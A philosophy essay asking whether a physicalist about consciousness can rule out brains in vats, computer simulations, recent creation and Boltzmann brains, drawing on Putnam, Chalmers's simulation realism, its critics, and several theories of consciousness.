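# Brains in vats, simulations and recent creation: can a physicalist about consciousness rule them out?

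## The scenarios, and what physicalism says about consciousness

A sceptical hypothesis is a scenario in which your experience is as it is now but most of your ordinary beliefs are false. René Descartes described the most famous one in 1641, in which an evil demon causes all your sensations, and the earth, the sky and your own body do not exist. Philosophers now more often discuss the brain in a vat, a living brain outside any body, connected to a computer that supplies its inputs and receives its outputs.

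They changed the example partly because of physicalism (also called materialism), the view that the physical facts fix all the facts, including those about consciousness. Nothing physical exists in the demon's world, so a physicalist holds that your mind could not exist there either. The modern sceptic therefore offers a scenario that is consistent with physicalism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism*. A physicalist cannot dismiss the vat on the same grounds as the demon. It is less clear what other arguments she has against the vat and newer scenarios like it, or whether your apparent memories would help her. An apparent memory is a present state that seems to be a memory, whether or not the event happened.

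### Five scenarios

*The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers 2005) gives the standard set-up for lifelong envatment. A brain floats in a laboratory, connected to a computer that simulates a world, including a body for the brain. When light strikes the simulated body's eyes, the brain receives the signals that real eyes would have sent. When the brain sends a command to walk, the simulated legs move. The brain has always lived like this. It is a living human brain in the same internal state as yours, and it did go through the years of experience it seems to remember, but it has no real body or ordinary surroundings. Other people may or may not exist, since many envatted brains might share one simulation or yours might be the only one.

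In recent envatment, you led an ordinary life until someone connected you to the computer, perhaps yesterday. Chalmers imagines that he seems to fly to Las Vegas and gamble in a casino while he is really in a laboratory in Tucson. His belief that he is in a casino is false, but his beliefs that he was born in Sydney and that the oceans contain water are still true. The scenario undermines your beliefs about your present surroundings and whatever you have learned since you were connected, but it leaves most of your older knowledge intact.

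Pure simulation removes the biological brain as well. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) distinguishes "biosims", biological creatures connected to a simulation, from pure sims, whose brains are part of the simulation. *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation*, an extract in Nautilus from Chalmers's book *Reality+*, takes its examples from the film *The Matrix*, where the hero Neo is a biosim and his pursuer Agent Smith is a pure sim. A pure simulation keeps only your brain's organisation, with parts of a computer affecting one another in the pattern in which your neurons do. Statistical arguments that we may be living in a simulation mostly concern pure simulations, because pure sims would probably be easier to make in large numbers.

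The recent-creation hypothesis is that the world, or you alone, came into existence a short time ago, complete with fossils and apparent memories. In Bertrand Russell's version, which is the best known, the world is five minutes old. Chalmers points out that most of your beliefs about the current state of the world would still be true, but a great many of your beliefs about the past would be false. He calls this a partial sceptical hypothesis because whether most of your beliefs would be false depends on how you count them. The scenarios can also be combined, so you might have come into existence recently in a simulation that is itself new.

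A Boltzmann brain, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, is a brain-like arrangement of matter that forms by a chance fluctuation. Some physical theories predict that short-lived humanlike brains will form this way infinitely many times in an infinite space. Such a brain has no body, no past and usually almost no future, and no computer feeds it orderly signals. It shares only its momentary arrangement with your brain, and whether that is enough for consciousness is an open question.

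### Physicalism and supervenience

Philosophers usually state physicalism with the help of a relation called supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) introduces it through an example of David Lewis's, a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but there is nothing to it except a dot or the lack of a dot at each point. Two pictures with the same dots in the same places cannot differ in symmetry. Symmetry supervenes on the dots, and a physicalist claims that the mental supervenes on the physical in the same way: no mental difference without a physical one. The general definition runs:

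*Physicalism is true at a possible world w if and only if every world that is a physical duplicate of w is a duplicate of w in every respect.*

This claim needs some repair, because physicalists do not want to rule out a world that is physically just like ours but also contains a little ghostly ectoplasm that affects nothing. Frank Jackson's solution, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Physicalism*, is to consider only minimal physical duplicates, worlds that contain the physical things and nothing extra. A harder problem is that some dualists also accept supervenience. They hold that mind and matter are distinct in nature but that the physical facts necessitate the mental ones. Many philosophers therefore treat supervenience as necessary for physicalism but not sufficient. What follows relies only on its being necessary.

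The definition requires the same physical facts to bring the same mental facts, but allows different physical facts to bring the same mental facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this flexibility as a merit, since physically very different creatures might share a psychology. So supervenience leaves open whether a computer could feel what you feel.

The definition also compares whole worlds, so it doesn't settle what a brain in a vat feels, even if that brain matches yours neuron for neuron. Its surroundings differ from yours, so its world is not a physical duplicate of your world. To conclude that it feels as you do, you need a claim about the brain alone. Adam Pautz distinguishes the two claims in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*. He thinks everyone accepts that subjects who are physical duplicates both inside and out must be alike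 in what their experience presents to them. Phenomenal internalism is the stronger claim that internal physical duplicates must have the same experiences, whatever their surroundings. Pautz states it as a necessary truth about all possible worlds, but the vat is a threat even on a weaker version, which says that internal duplicates have the same experiences given our laws of nature. Phenomenal externalists reject internalism and hold that experience also depends on surroundings or history.

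Physicalists disagree about this. Pautz, in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World*, lists the philosophers Ned Block and David Papineau and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi among the internalists. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye are externalists, who hold that seeing a tomato as round means having a brain state that tracks round things in the world. If a brain formed by accident in a vat and has spent its whole life there alone, none of its states has ever had the function of tracking anything round. On the Dretske–Tye theory, which is fully physicalist, that brain therefore does not have your experience of the tomato, even if it matches your brain exactly. Pautz favours internalism on empirical grounds, but concedes that externalists can more easily explain in physical terms how experience can present shapes at all.

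Internalism is a thesis about how experience feels, so someone can accept it and still hold that the content of thoughts depends on surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* gives the example of a duplicate of you whose community also uses "arthritis" for conditions other than inflamed joints. The duplicate's "arthritis" thoughts seem to differ in content from yours, even though the two of you are internally identical.

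If internalism is true, it applies to both kinds of envatment and to recent creation, where the newly made person differs from you only in history. It also applies to a Boltzmann brain if the fluctuation lasts long enough for the brain to go through the same processes as yours. It does not apply to pure simulation, because a computer is not an internal physical duplicate of a brain. That scenario requires a different thesis, substrate independence, which holds that experience can arise in systems other than living brains, including digital computers.

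### The sceptical argument

The usual argument from a sceptical hypothesis has two premises.

1. You do not know that you are not a brain in a vat.
2. If you knew that you had hands, you could know that you are not a brain in a vat.
3. So you do not know that you have hands.

Almost any belief about the world around you can replace the belief about hands. The support for premise 1 is that your experience would be the same in the vat. Premise 2 rests on the assumption that a brain in a vat has no hands, and on the closure principle that if you know one thing and know that it entails another, you also know the other. Dretske offered a well-known counterexample to closure. You see zebras at the zoo and seem to know what they are, but your evidence, the stripes and the sign on the pen, does nothing to show that they are not mules in disguise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's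 *Skepticism*, the example works only if closure requires the same evidence to support both conclusions, which a defender of closure need not accept.

A scenario can also threaten knowledge without making a belief false. A Boltzmann brain might have an apparent memory that matches some real event. Its belief would be true only by luck, and few people would call it knowledge.

In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, Chalmers surveys the standard replies. Those who reject premise 1 appeal to God (Descartes), to the evidence of perception (G. E. Moore), to the claim that an ordinary world best explains our experience (Russell), or to an incoherence in the hypothesis (Hilary Putnam). Chalmers rejects premise 2. He thinks people in such scenarios have mostly true beliefs, so even if you are a lifelong brain in a vat, you still have hands. None of these replies uses physicalism as a premise.

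A variant of the argument relies on evidence instead of closure. Your experience fits the hypothesis that you have hands and the vat hypothesis equally well, so your evidence favours neither, and therefore you do not know that you have hands. Martin Smith, in *Underdetermination and Closure*, thinks this begs the question. If a fair die lands out of sight, your experience fits both its showing six and its showing a number from one to five, yet you have good reason to favour one to five. The sceptic may add that the vat hypothesis entails your experience, but this makes no difference, since you can write a description of your present experience into each hypothesis about the die, so that it too entails that experience.

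Smith is right that two hypotheses can fit an experience equally well without being equally supported. In the die example, the support comes from the odds, which were five to one before the throw and stay at five to one after an experience that both outcomes predict equally well. Nobody has comparable odds for having hands over being a brain in a vat. The example therefore removes a bad reason for scepticism but doesn't show what favours having hands. Smith counts apparent memories among the experiences that fit both hypotheses, so anyone who wants to use memory against the sceptic has to find a scenario that predicts those memories less well than an ordinary past does.

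In other cases, you are uncertain which person in a world you are. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Adam Elga imagines that Dr. Evil, in a battlestation on the moon, learns that someone has created a duplicate of him. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is the original. The rule behind this is self-locating indifference: you divide your credence, or degree of belief, equally among the observers in a world who, for all your evidence shows, might be you. Given that you live in a world with one embodied person and 999 envatted duplicates, all with your evidence, your credence that you are the embodied one should be one in a thousand. The rule allows you to think it very unlikely that the world contains any such duplicates, but if you accept that they exist, you can't simply assume that you are not one of them.

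Brian Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference*, replies that Elga's rule confuses uncertainty with risk. Dr. Evil does not know which of two people he is, but that does not mean he faces something like the toss of a fair coin. Weatherson also argues that such rules lead to incoherence in some paradoxical cases.

### What "ruling out" could mean

A physicalist might hope to show that a scenario is impossible, to know that it is false, or to show that it is improbable. Putnam pursues the first and most ambitious aim when he argues, from what an envatted person's words would refer to, that the thought "I am a brain in a vat" cannot be true. The second aim is weaker, because you can know that something is false even if it is possible. Your street could have burned down last year, but you know that it didn't. The sceptical argument is about this kind of knowledge, as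 is the thesis Chalmers defends in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, that we cannot know we are not in a simulation. The third aim is weaker still, because you can be fairly confident that a hidden die does not show six without knowing that it doesn't.

As a claim about what exists, physicalism does not rule out any of the five scenarios, because vats, computers and fluctuations are physical things. Suppose that you are a brain in a vat and that internalism is true. Every physical duplicate of your world contains the same brain in the same state, and so the same experience, and physicalism can be as true of that world as of any other. A physicalist will object to recent creation by a supernatural being, but not to a chance event that produced the same result. Whether an envatted person who *says* "everything is physical" says something true is a further puzzle, and the answer depends on what "physical"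 means in her language.

So a physicalist needs a further premise to rule out any of these scenarios. For example, Barta quotes Chalmers as saying that if simulations cannot be conscious, then the fact that we are conscious rules out pure simulation from the start. The inference is valid, but supervenience does not imply that simulations cannot be conscious. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that felt experience depends on electrical oscillations in living neurons, while Chalmers thinks that the pattern of activity matters and the material does not. Supervenience is compatible with both views. The further premise could also be about the meaning of words, the number of observers of each kind, or the value of apparent memories as evidence.

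Dualists and idealists face sceptical scenarios too. A dualist, who holds that the mind is something beyond the physical, may believe that laws of nature link brain states to experiences. If those laws depend only on what happens inside the brain, an envatted brain has experiences on her view just as it does on an internalist physicalist's. She also has to worry about the demon. An idealist, who holds that appearances make up reality, can more easily answer doubts about the present. As Chalmers explains the view, if it systematically appears that you have hands, then you have them. But an idealist can still wonder whether the appearances began five minutes ago.

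Physicalism, then, rules out the demon. It also implies that your mind depends on the kind of thing that an engineer might build or chance might assemble. A physicalist can't reply, as some dualists could, that a brain assembled by chance has no soul. A physicalist who thinks that such a brain feels nothing has to name a physical difference between it and you, whether in its surroundings, its history or the way it works.

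## What an envatted person's words refer to, and whether physicalism is true for them

The boldest premise a physicalist could add to argue against the vat hypothesis is Putnam's premise about what words refer to. If his argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) works, you can know without looking around you that you have not always been a brain in a vat.

### Putnam's argument

The argument relies on Putnam's earlier thought experiment about Twin Earth, a distant planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. Your double there uses the word "water" exactly as you do, but he refers to XYZ, because that is what he and his teachers have always drunk and washed in. If you suddenly found yourself on Twin Earth, looked at a lake and thought "that's water", you would be wrong, as Hanley (2016) points out in *Skepticism revisited*.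 So what a word refers to depends partly on what its users have had causal contact with.

Putnam applies this to a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat.

1. A word such as "brain" or "vat" refers to the kind of thing with which its users have had the right sort of causal contact.
2. A lifelong envatted brain has never had that contact with brains or vats. When it seems to see a brain, the cause is a state of the computer.
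3. So in its language "brain" refers to something in the computer, or to nothing.
4. The envatted brain is a living organ and not something in the computer. Its sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is therefore false, or at any rate not true.
5. If you have never been in a vat, your sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false as well. So it isn't true in either case.

The contact can be indirect. Most people have never touched a brain, but they learned the word from people whose use of it traces back to brains. Thorpe (2018), in *Closure Scepticism and The Vat Argument*, rules this out by supposing that the universe contains nothing except the brain and its equipment. He also puts the argument in terms of concepts. If you had always been in the vat, you would have no concept of a brain and could not consider the hypothesis that you are one. Since you are considering it, the hypothesis is false.

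A sceptic may object that this is circular, because you can't be sure you have the concept of a brain until you are sure that you are not in the vat. Thorpe replies that anyone who follows the sceptic's argument is already entertaining the hypothesis, so she must have the concepts needed to do so. He sets aside the worry that you might be in a situation you cannot describe, but that worry seems reasonable. A scientist who looks into the vat can truly say that there is a brain in it, and the brain's lack of words for this does little to remove the worry.

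Physicalism makes a causal theory of reference attractive, though it doesn't entail one. If the physical facts fix everything, they fix what your thoughts are about. The firing of your neurons alone doesn't seem to determine whether you are thinking about H2O or XYZ, since your double's neurons fire in the same way. Your causal history is a physical fact that could make the difference, just as a photograph shows one identical twin rather than the other because of who stood in front of the camera. A dualist might say that the mind simply grasps its objects, but a physicalist would have to explain how a brain could do that. But her theory needn't be purely causal. Frank Jackson and David Lewis hold that a word refers to whatever fits a description that itself mentions causes, and Thorpe thinks they are probably committed to the same result. A physicalist who accepts either kind of theory can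 remain a phenomenal internalist.

### General terms and recent envatment

Putnam's argument depends on the choice of words. Chalmers argues that you can be sure you are not in the Matrix, because that name refers to a particular system in a film you have seen, and you can't be inside that system. But it doesn't follow that you are not in *a* matrix, meaning a computer simulation of a world. He defines "envatted" in a similarly general way, as having a cognitive system that receives its inputs from such a simulation and sends its outputs to it. The definition does not mention brains, and he thinks its words mean the same inside a simulation as outside, so he concludes that Putnam's argument is a red herring.

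Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, make the same point about pure simulation. The idea of a computer is essentially mathematical, and Alan Turing's definition of it applies equally to simulated machines and to the machines that run them. This is plausible, because a simulated computer that adds seven and five really does compute the sum, even if a simulated brain is not a brain. A simulated person who has only ever used simulated computers has therefore encountered real computing, and can correctly think that she is in a computer simulation. Schneider and Olum add that even if her thought differed in content from an ordinary person's, neither could detect the difference, so neither could use it to find out whether she was simulated.

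The argument has a further gap if someone designed the simulation. The designers presumably modelled its simulated brains on real ones. A causal chain would then run from real brains, through the designers, to the envatted person's word "brain", a little like the chain by which a child learns about lions from a picture book. It is hard to say whether this is the right sort of chain for the word to refer to real brains. Thorpe discusses a related case of Tim Button's, in which visitors from Earth observe a planet of envatted brains, and replies that a sceptic using such cases must first defend a controversial theory of concepts.

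Recent envatment is a more obvious problem for Putnam's argument. If someone put your brain in a vat last year, you had decades of ordinary contact with brains and with people who talk about them, so you can now truly think "I am a brain in a vat". The same goes for a person whose mind was copied into a computer overnight, since, as Schneider and Olum say, the copy's words presumably keep their old referents at first. Many philosophers have concluded that Putnam's argument does nothing against scepticism, because the sceptic can suppose that the envatment was recent.

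Thorpe disagrees, at least where the sceptic argues from closure. That sceptic can only undermine beliefs that are incompatible with her scenario, so recent envatment doesn't undermine your older beliefs. You can therefore reject the scenario using your older beliefs that nobody was close to having the technology and that nobody had a reason to do this to you. Thorpe compares the scenario to the idea that his laptop vanished while he was looking out of the window, and that a freak reflection in a glass table now makes it look as if it were still there. His visual experience alone doesn't rule this out, but together with what he knows about light, it does.

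The sceptic can move the date of envatment back until you have no earlier beliefs to rely on. But then you would have entered the vat before you learned what a brain is, and Putnam's argument applies again. She can instead suppose that you were in a vat until last year and have had a body since. This scenario doesn't cast doubt on your beliefs about the past year, and Thorpe points out that nobody has come across any old envatting machinery in that time. Finally, she can combine the two and suppose that you spent your life in a vat, got a body for an instant and went straight back. Putnam's argument applies here too, because an instant is too short to learn what a brain is.

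Thorpe says that this reply works only against a sceptic who lets you keep your ordinary beliefs until she has given you a reason to doubt them. The reply also depends heavily on memory. Suppose you grew up in a world where envatment was common, and the people who put you in the vat erased your memories of the technology. You would still have the concept of a brain, but the beliefs that Thorpe wants to use against recent envatment would be false. His fallback is that this kind of scenario still leaves many other empirical beliefs intact, so the sceptic doesn't get the sweeping conclusion she wanted. That seems right, but it only limits how much the scenario gives you reason to doubt, and doesn't rule the scenario out.

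Chalmers rejects recent envatment for a different reason. The hypothesis requires one explanation for your experiences before the operation and a quite different one for those since, although they form a single regular series. An ordinary world explains both in the same way, and so does a lifelong simulation. This counts against recent envatment without any theory of reference, but it doesn't count against lifelong envatment.

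A lifelong scenario described in Chalmers's general terms is also the hardest case for Thorpe. He considers a sceptic who stops mentioning brains and claims only that you have the experience you do and that your empirical beliefs are false. Thorpe replies that this claim explains nothing, so you may prefer the ordinary explanation of your experience. But "a computer simulation has always supplied my inputs" does explain your experience, without using the word "brain". If Chalmers is right about the words in it, you can't use Putnam's argument against it. The remaining question is whether it would make your other beliefs false.

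### Simulation realism

Chalmers accepts simulation realism, the view that people in a thorough simulation have mostly true beliefs about their world. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* he argues for it by breaking the hypothesis of lifelong envatment into three claims.

- **Creation:** beings outside physical space and time created physical space and time and everything in them.
- **Computation:** a level of computation underlies the smallest physical processes, as those processes underlie chemistry.
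- **Mind and body:** your mind consists of processes outside physical space and time, but has always received its perceptions from the physical world and acted on it.

None of these would show that you have no hands. They would be surprising discoveries about where hands come from, what they consist of and how your mind is related to them. Many religious people accept the first, some physicists have taken the second seriously, and Descartes held something like the third. According to Chalmers, if we combine all three and add that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world, we have described exactly the same situation as lifelong envatment. So if you came to believe that you had always been envatted, you should conclude that your hands consist of bits, not that you have none.

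Chalmers uses two principles to answer the objection that a simulation of a hand is not a hand. The first is that any computation detailed enough to simulate all of physics has enough causal structure that it could underlie physics. The second is that if a computation could underlie physics, it doesn't matter what carries it out or whether anyone meant it as a simulation. He also requires that the computation cause your experiences in the right way, so a simulation running with nobody connected to it would be just a simulation.

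Putnam suggested in passing that an envatted brain might be right when it thinks "there is a tree in front of me", because its word "tree" might refer to trees in the image or to parts of the program. Chalmers accepts the conclusion but rejects the reason, because causal contact is not enough for reference. A real process, the removal of oxygen, caused people to talk about "phlogiston", but the word refers to nothing. A critic could say the same of "tree" in the vat. Also, words such as "three", "see" and "philosopher" don't seem to change their reference on Twin Earth, so a causal theory can't show that the thought "I am talking to three philosophers" is true in a vat.

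In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism* he therefore supplies a theory of what physical words mean. Take a theory that mentions charge and write it as *T*(charge). Now replace the word with a variable:

*There is a property φ such that T(φ).*

This sentence does not contain the word "charge". It asserts that some property does everything the theory attributes to charge, and Chalmers thinks that "charge" means the property that does all of this, or the central part of it. He treats mass, distance and time in the same way. This view makes the argument for simulation realism short.

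1. Every claim about the physical world is equivalent to a claim about structure.
2. If a positive claim about structure is true in an ordinary world, it is true in a complete simulation of that world.
3. So if a positive physical claim is true in an ordinary world, it is true in a complete simulation of that world.

"Structure" has to include more than logic and mathematics. In the 1920s the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap noticed that a purely logical description of a pattern is true of almost any collection with enough members. Chalmers therefore adds causes, laws, natural properties and links to experience. These additions make premise 2 harder to defend, because the laws of a simulation can be broken and causal influences in it pass through a processor. He replies that we might discover the same about an unsimulated world. If we learned that a god sustains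 the law of gravity from moment to moment, we would not conclude that nothing has mass.

He also doesn't have to say that a simulated skyscraper is heavy. The Empire State Building has a mass of 331 million kilograms, and a perfect simulation of it might run on a few grams of circuitry. "Mass" refers to whatever property plays the role of mass *for us*. If we are not in a simulation, that property isn't computational and the simulated building doesn't have it. If we are in one, mass has always been a computational property, and the real Empire State Building still has a mass of 331 million kilograms.

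### Three critics

Terry Horgan thinks that a brain in a vat has mostly false beliefs, because experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties such as shape and distance. We attribute those very properties to the things around us, and the things around an envatted brain don't have them in the pattern it supposes. Chalmers, in reply, partly agrees. He says that experience presents space as Euclidean, the same for every observer and the basic container of everything, and that nothing in a simulation is in space of this kind, which he calls "Edenic". But if modern physics is right, nothing in our world is in Edenic space either, and it is still true that some people are over six feet tall. He argues in the same way that apples are red even though they lack the simple quality of redness they seem to have.

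Horgan accepts something like this for colour, but not for space. He thinks there are limits on what our spatial words could refer to, and that the contents of a computer fall outside them. Chalmers finds these limits unclear. The example of relativity only partly supports him. It shows that our beliefs about space can survive one large correction, but a pattern in a computer's memory is further from what we have in mind than a relativistic distance is. Chalmers has better evidence in the fact that some physicists think space emerges from something that is not spatial, and nobody takes them to be denying that tables exist.

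Christopher Peacocke makes a related point by describing a world with two dimensions of space, where sounds interact only when they are close in pitch. Pitch in that world does much of what a third spatial dimension would do, but it isn't one. Chalmers replies that pitch would be a spatial dimension if it had also always caused experiences of location. He thinks that if we discovered this about our own world, we would say that one dimension of our space consists of pitch.

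Hanley's objection concerns words that keep the same reference inside and outside a simulation. Chalmers needs some such words, since "envatted" has to mean the same in both places. But "desert" and "city" seem to keep their reference too, because they classify things by what they do more than by what they consist of. Suppose that you are an envatted brain in Tucson, and that in your simulated life you live somewhere green and believe that you are not in a desert city. Your belief is true in the simulated world but, it seems, false in the outer one. Hanley calls this "semantic strangeness", and thinks that if you can't exclude it, you don't know that you are not in a desert city. Denying that anything in a simulation is really a city doesn't avoid the problem if the outer world is itself a simulation, because then the cities of both worlds consist of bits.

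Chalmers does not seem to have answered Hanley directly, but he had already considered a brain that thinks it is walking in the sun while it floats in a dark room. He says that the brain is in the dark room and the person is not. If Descartes were right, your immaterial mind would get no sun, but it wouldn't follow that you were wrong to think you were outdoors. By the same reasoning, your brain could be in a desert city without you being there. Hanley's main examples are also denials, such as "I am not in a desert city" and "there is no world in which I am envatted", whereas Chalmers defends only positive claims and concedes that we may be unable to know that there isn't more to the world than we have found. So semantic strangeness threatens some beliefs about what is not the case, but not the belief that you have hands.

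Avnur (2023), in *Veridicalism and Scepticism*, grants that Chalmers is right about tables but questions what this gains us. The sceptic says she doesn't know whether there is a table here, because she might be in a vat. Chalmers can say that there is a table here, but he doesn't know whether it is a simulated table or an idea in a demon's mind. Neither of them knows what causes the experience. Avnur points out that the sceptic could even invent a word, "tabby", for whatever causes her table experiences and plays the role of a table. She would then know as much about tabbies as Chalmers does about tables, but she would still be a sceptic.

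One reply, which Avnur credits to correspondence with Chalmers, is that simulation realism saves our *ordinary* beliefs, and nobody ordinarily believes in tabbies. Avnur answers that the number of beliefs we save doesn't matter if we can't exclude a single possibility that the sceptic raised. Another reply is that we can live without knowing the ultimate nature of tables, as people once lived without knowing that water is H2O. But people could investigate water. If a simulation supplies all your evidence, its designers could have planted whatever you find, so no investigation would tell you what tables ultimately are.

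Avnur is right that simulation realism excludes no scenario. Chalmers's answer is still a real improvement on the sceptic's if you only want to know whether there is a table to put your cup on. But a physicalist wants to know more than that, because physicalism is a claim about the ultimate nature of things.

### Physicalism in the vat

A woman who has always been an envatted brain might believe that everything is physical. On Chalmers's reading, her word "physics" refers to the computational processes that make up the world she perceives. Her brain is not one of these processes. It lies outside her space and time, receives perceptions from her world and sends back decisions. He says this is a concrete way in which Descartes's dualism might have turned out to be true, and that the interaction is not mysterious because cables carry the signals.

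Her belief that everything is physical also fails the test of supervenience. An exact duplicate of everything she calls physical, including the simulated stars and her simulated body, need not include her mind, because somebody could run the same simulation with no brain attached. (If simulated brains are conscious, the duplicate would include a mind, but it would be a second mind that matches hers.) The scientist beside the vat can truly say that everything is physical, including the woman's mind. So she may live in a wholly physical universe and still be wrong when she says "everything is physical".

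She could avoid the mistake by using "physical" as a general term for anything, in any world, that obeys laws and is not fundamentally mental. What she says may then be true, but it would be true because of her envatted brain, which no one in her world has ever examined. Her evidence concerns only the things in her own space.

That evidence can be excellent. Suppose that she is a neuroscientist and that her patients are envatted too. When she opens a patient's skull she finds a brain, because the designers put a simulated one there. Chalmers points out that they could have tried to do without it, but that this would have had awkward results as soon as a doctor looked inside. He thinks it more natural to suppose that the simulated brain and the brain in the vat are always in matching states. She now passes a current through the patient's visual cortex, and the patient reports a flash of light.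 The same thing happens, step by step, in two places:

| | In her world | In the laboratory outside |
|---|---|---|
| The stimulus | Her electrode excites simulated neurons | The computer excites the matching neurons in the vat |
| The experience | She can't observe it | The patient's brain changes state, and he sees a flash |
| The report | The simulated mouth says "I saw a light" | The brain sends the command to speak |

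Her notes will read just like those of a colleague in an unsimulated hospital, as they would if she studied strokes or anaesthetics. She will find no gap in the chain of causes from eye to hand where an outside mind might have to intervene. Chalmers describes several ways to connect the body. The simulated brain could control it while the computer ignores the commands from the vat, or the reverse, or the computer could average the two. As long as the brains match, the body behaves the same way in each case. The two findings that most encourage physicalists are that changing the brain changes experience and that bodily movements have sufficient causes in the brain. Both would look the same to her even though her mind is outside her physical world.

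But they would look the same only if the designers were careful. Chalmers says that two systems which start out alike and receive the same inputs will stay alike, chance aside. But an electrode in the cortex is not an input through the senses. In a vat connected only at the sensory and motor nerves, the experimenter's current would excite the simulated neurons but the patient would feel nothing, which would be striking evidence for dualism. Drinking wine would be a similar test without a laboratory. In such a vat, a bottle of wine would blur your vision, if the computer simulated that, but leave your judgement clear. The ordinary evidence that experience depends on the brain therefore counts against simple vats, but not against a vat whose computer also passes on the effects of electrodes and alcohol to the brain, because the evidence is just as probable there as in an ordinary world.

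A physicalist can reply that the same is true of every empirical theory. Chemists and geologists can't rule out that they are in a carefully designed simulation either, and as Avnur says, its designers could have planted any scientific evidence. On this view, if that possibility is no reason to doubt the periodic table, it is no reason to doubt physicalism.

The reply is a fair defence of the envatted person's method, since she is as reasonable in believing physicalism as she is in believing chemistry. But if simulation realism is true, her chemistry is correct and her physicalism is false. Her elements exist and combine as she thinks they do, and Chalmers says she is also right that germs cause disease. Simulation realism offers physicalists limited comfort, because it preserves most of the scientific beliefs of someone envatted for life, but physicalism is one of the few beliefs it doesn't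 preserve.

Her best argument against being envatted is probably simplicity. If she is envatted, every person has two brains, one in the skull and one in a vat, and something has to keep them in step, whereas otherwise each person has only one. This is a reason to think envatment unlikely, though not a proof that it is false. Physicalism adds little to the argument, since a dualist could make it too.

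The argument has no force against pure simulation, where there is only one brain and the mind-body claim no longer applies. If simulated brains can be conscious, her mind arises from processes inside the world she studies, and what her experiments suggest about it is true. Not everyone thinks simulated brains can be conscious. Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, argue that if panpsychism is true, and mind is a basic feature of matter, the only way to live in a simulation may be as a brain in a vat. Some software people could also be non-physical in their own sense of "physical". Chalmers describes simulations in which one set of rules governs the creatures' thinking and another governs their surroundings. Scientists there would find nothing in their world that does their thinking, and would correctly become dualists. We do find something in our heads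 that seems to do our thinking, so the evidence for physicalism does count against our being in this kind of simulation.

Even if we live in a pure simulation, it remains open what runs it. Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Kant Meets Cyberpunk*, observes that computation does not require anything spatial, so if we are in a simulation, space may be only the way things have to appear to us. In *How to Build an Immaterial Computer* (2017), he says that we would have no particularly good reason to think the computer was material. It would have to be a concrete thing that exists in time and changes from state to state, but an immaterial soul could meet those conditions. His example, in the 2019 post *Why I Write Weird Stuff, Like "Kant Meets Cyberpunk"*, is a spirit called Angel, who runs our world by humming sadly while moving back and forth along an imagined musical score.

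He offers this as a possibility, not as something likely. If it were true, people in Angel's world could trace every thought to a neuron, and every neuron would consist of states of a spirit. A physicalist who claims only that the mind depends on the brain would be right, but she would be wrong if she also claimed, as most physicalists do, that brains are not fundamentally mental. She could not discover this error by experimenting on brains.

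## Which theories of consciousness allow experience in a vat, a computer or a random brain

If simulations cannot be conscious, you can rule out being purely simulated, because you are conscious. The same reasoning applies to Boltzmann brains. To use this argument, a physicalist needs a theory of which physical things have experiences, and the main theories disagree about several of the scenarios.

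### Five theories

On the identity theory, an experience just is a state of the brain, as lightning is an electrical discharge. Pain might be a certain pattern of firing in certain neurons. The brain's location and history don't matter, so an envatted brain can have your experiences whether it entered the vat yesterday or has always been there. A Boltzmann brain can have them too if it lasts long enough. A simulated brain has no neurons, so it can't be in the same state. The computer might have experiences of some other kind, but the theory gives no particular reason to expect it.

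Functionalists find this too narrow, because it seems to imply that a creature with a very different brain could never be in pain. They hold that consciousness depends on what a system does, not what it is made of (Anil Seth, *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, 2025). For them, pain is whatever state tends to result from injury and to cause wincing and a wish for it to stop. The system's internal causal structure matters as well as its inputs and outputs. In both kinds of envatment, the computer stands in for the body, so the brain's states keep their roles and, on this view, the brain is conscious.

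Computational functionalists think the organisation that matters is a computation, so they also expect a simulated brain to be conscious if it carries out the right one. Other functionalists may disagree. Seth points out that a digital computer can only approximate some functions, such as those involving continuous electromagnetic fields. Also, in Turing's kind of computation, only the order of the steps matters, not how long they take. The Boltzmann brain is a hard case for any functionalist. If only the causal relations among the brain's own parts count, it has the right organisation for as long as it lasts. But if the role of pain includes the behaviour that pain leads to, it is unclear whether any state of a brain with no body plays that role.

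On biological views, consciousness depends on something that living things have and computers lack. Godfrey-Smith favours electrical oscillations in neurons. Seth and the philosopher Evan Thompson favour autopoiesis, the process by which an organism keeps producing its own parts and maintaining its boundary. A brain in a vat is living tissue, so it probably qualifies, but if consciousness involves regulating a whole body, the vat might have to supply more than blood and signals. A pure simulation does not qualify. A Boltzmann brain might have the oscillations for a moment, but it is falling apart rather than maintaining itself, so it lacks autopoiesis.

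According to Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness depends on how much the parts of a physical system together constrain one another's past and future states, beyond what they do separately. The system's history and surroundings don't matter, so both envatted brains are conscious, and so is a Boltzmann brain while its neurons can still affect one another. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) describes a result by Graham Findlay and colleagues that an ordinary computer can simulate another system with complete functional accuracy and yet, by IIT's standards, lack that system's experience, because the hardware has a different causal structure. Kanai and Ma reply that this result depends on treating the hardware elements as the system's units, and on IIT's postulate that a system is conscious at only one level of detail.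 Without these assumptions, the simulated neurons might be the right units to examine.

On the tracking theories of Dretske and Tye, as Saad presents them in *Lessons from the Void*, you experience something as blue if you are in an internal state that plays a suitable functional role and tracks blue. A state tracks blue if it would vary with the presence of blue under optimal conditions. Some tracking theorists define optimal conditions by evolution and others by what is statistically normal. On either definition, a brain recently put in a vat should keep its experiences.

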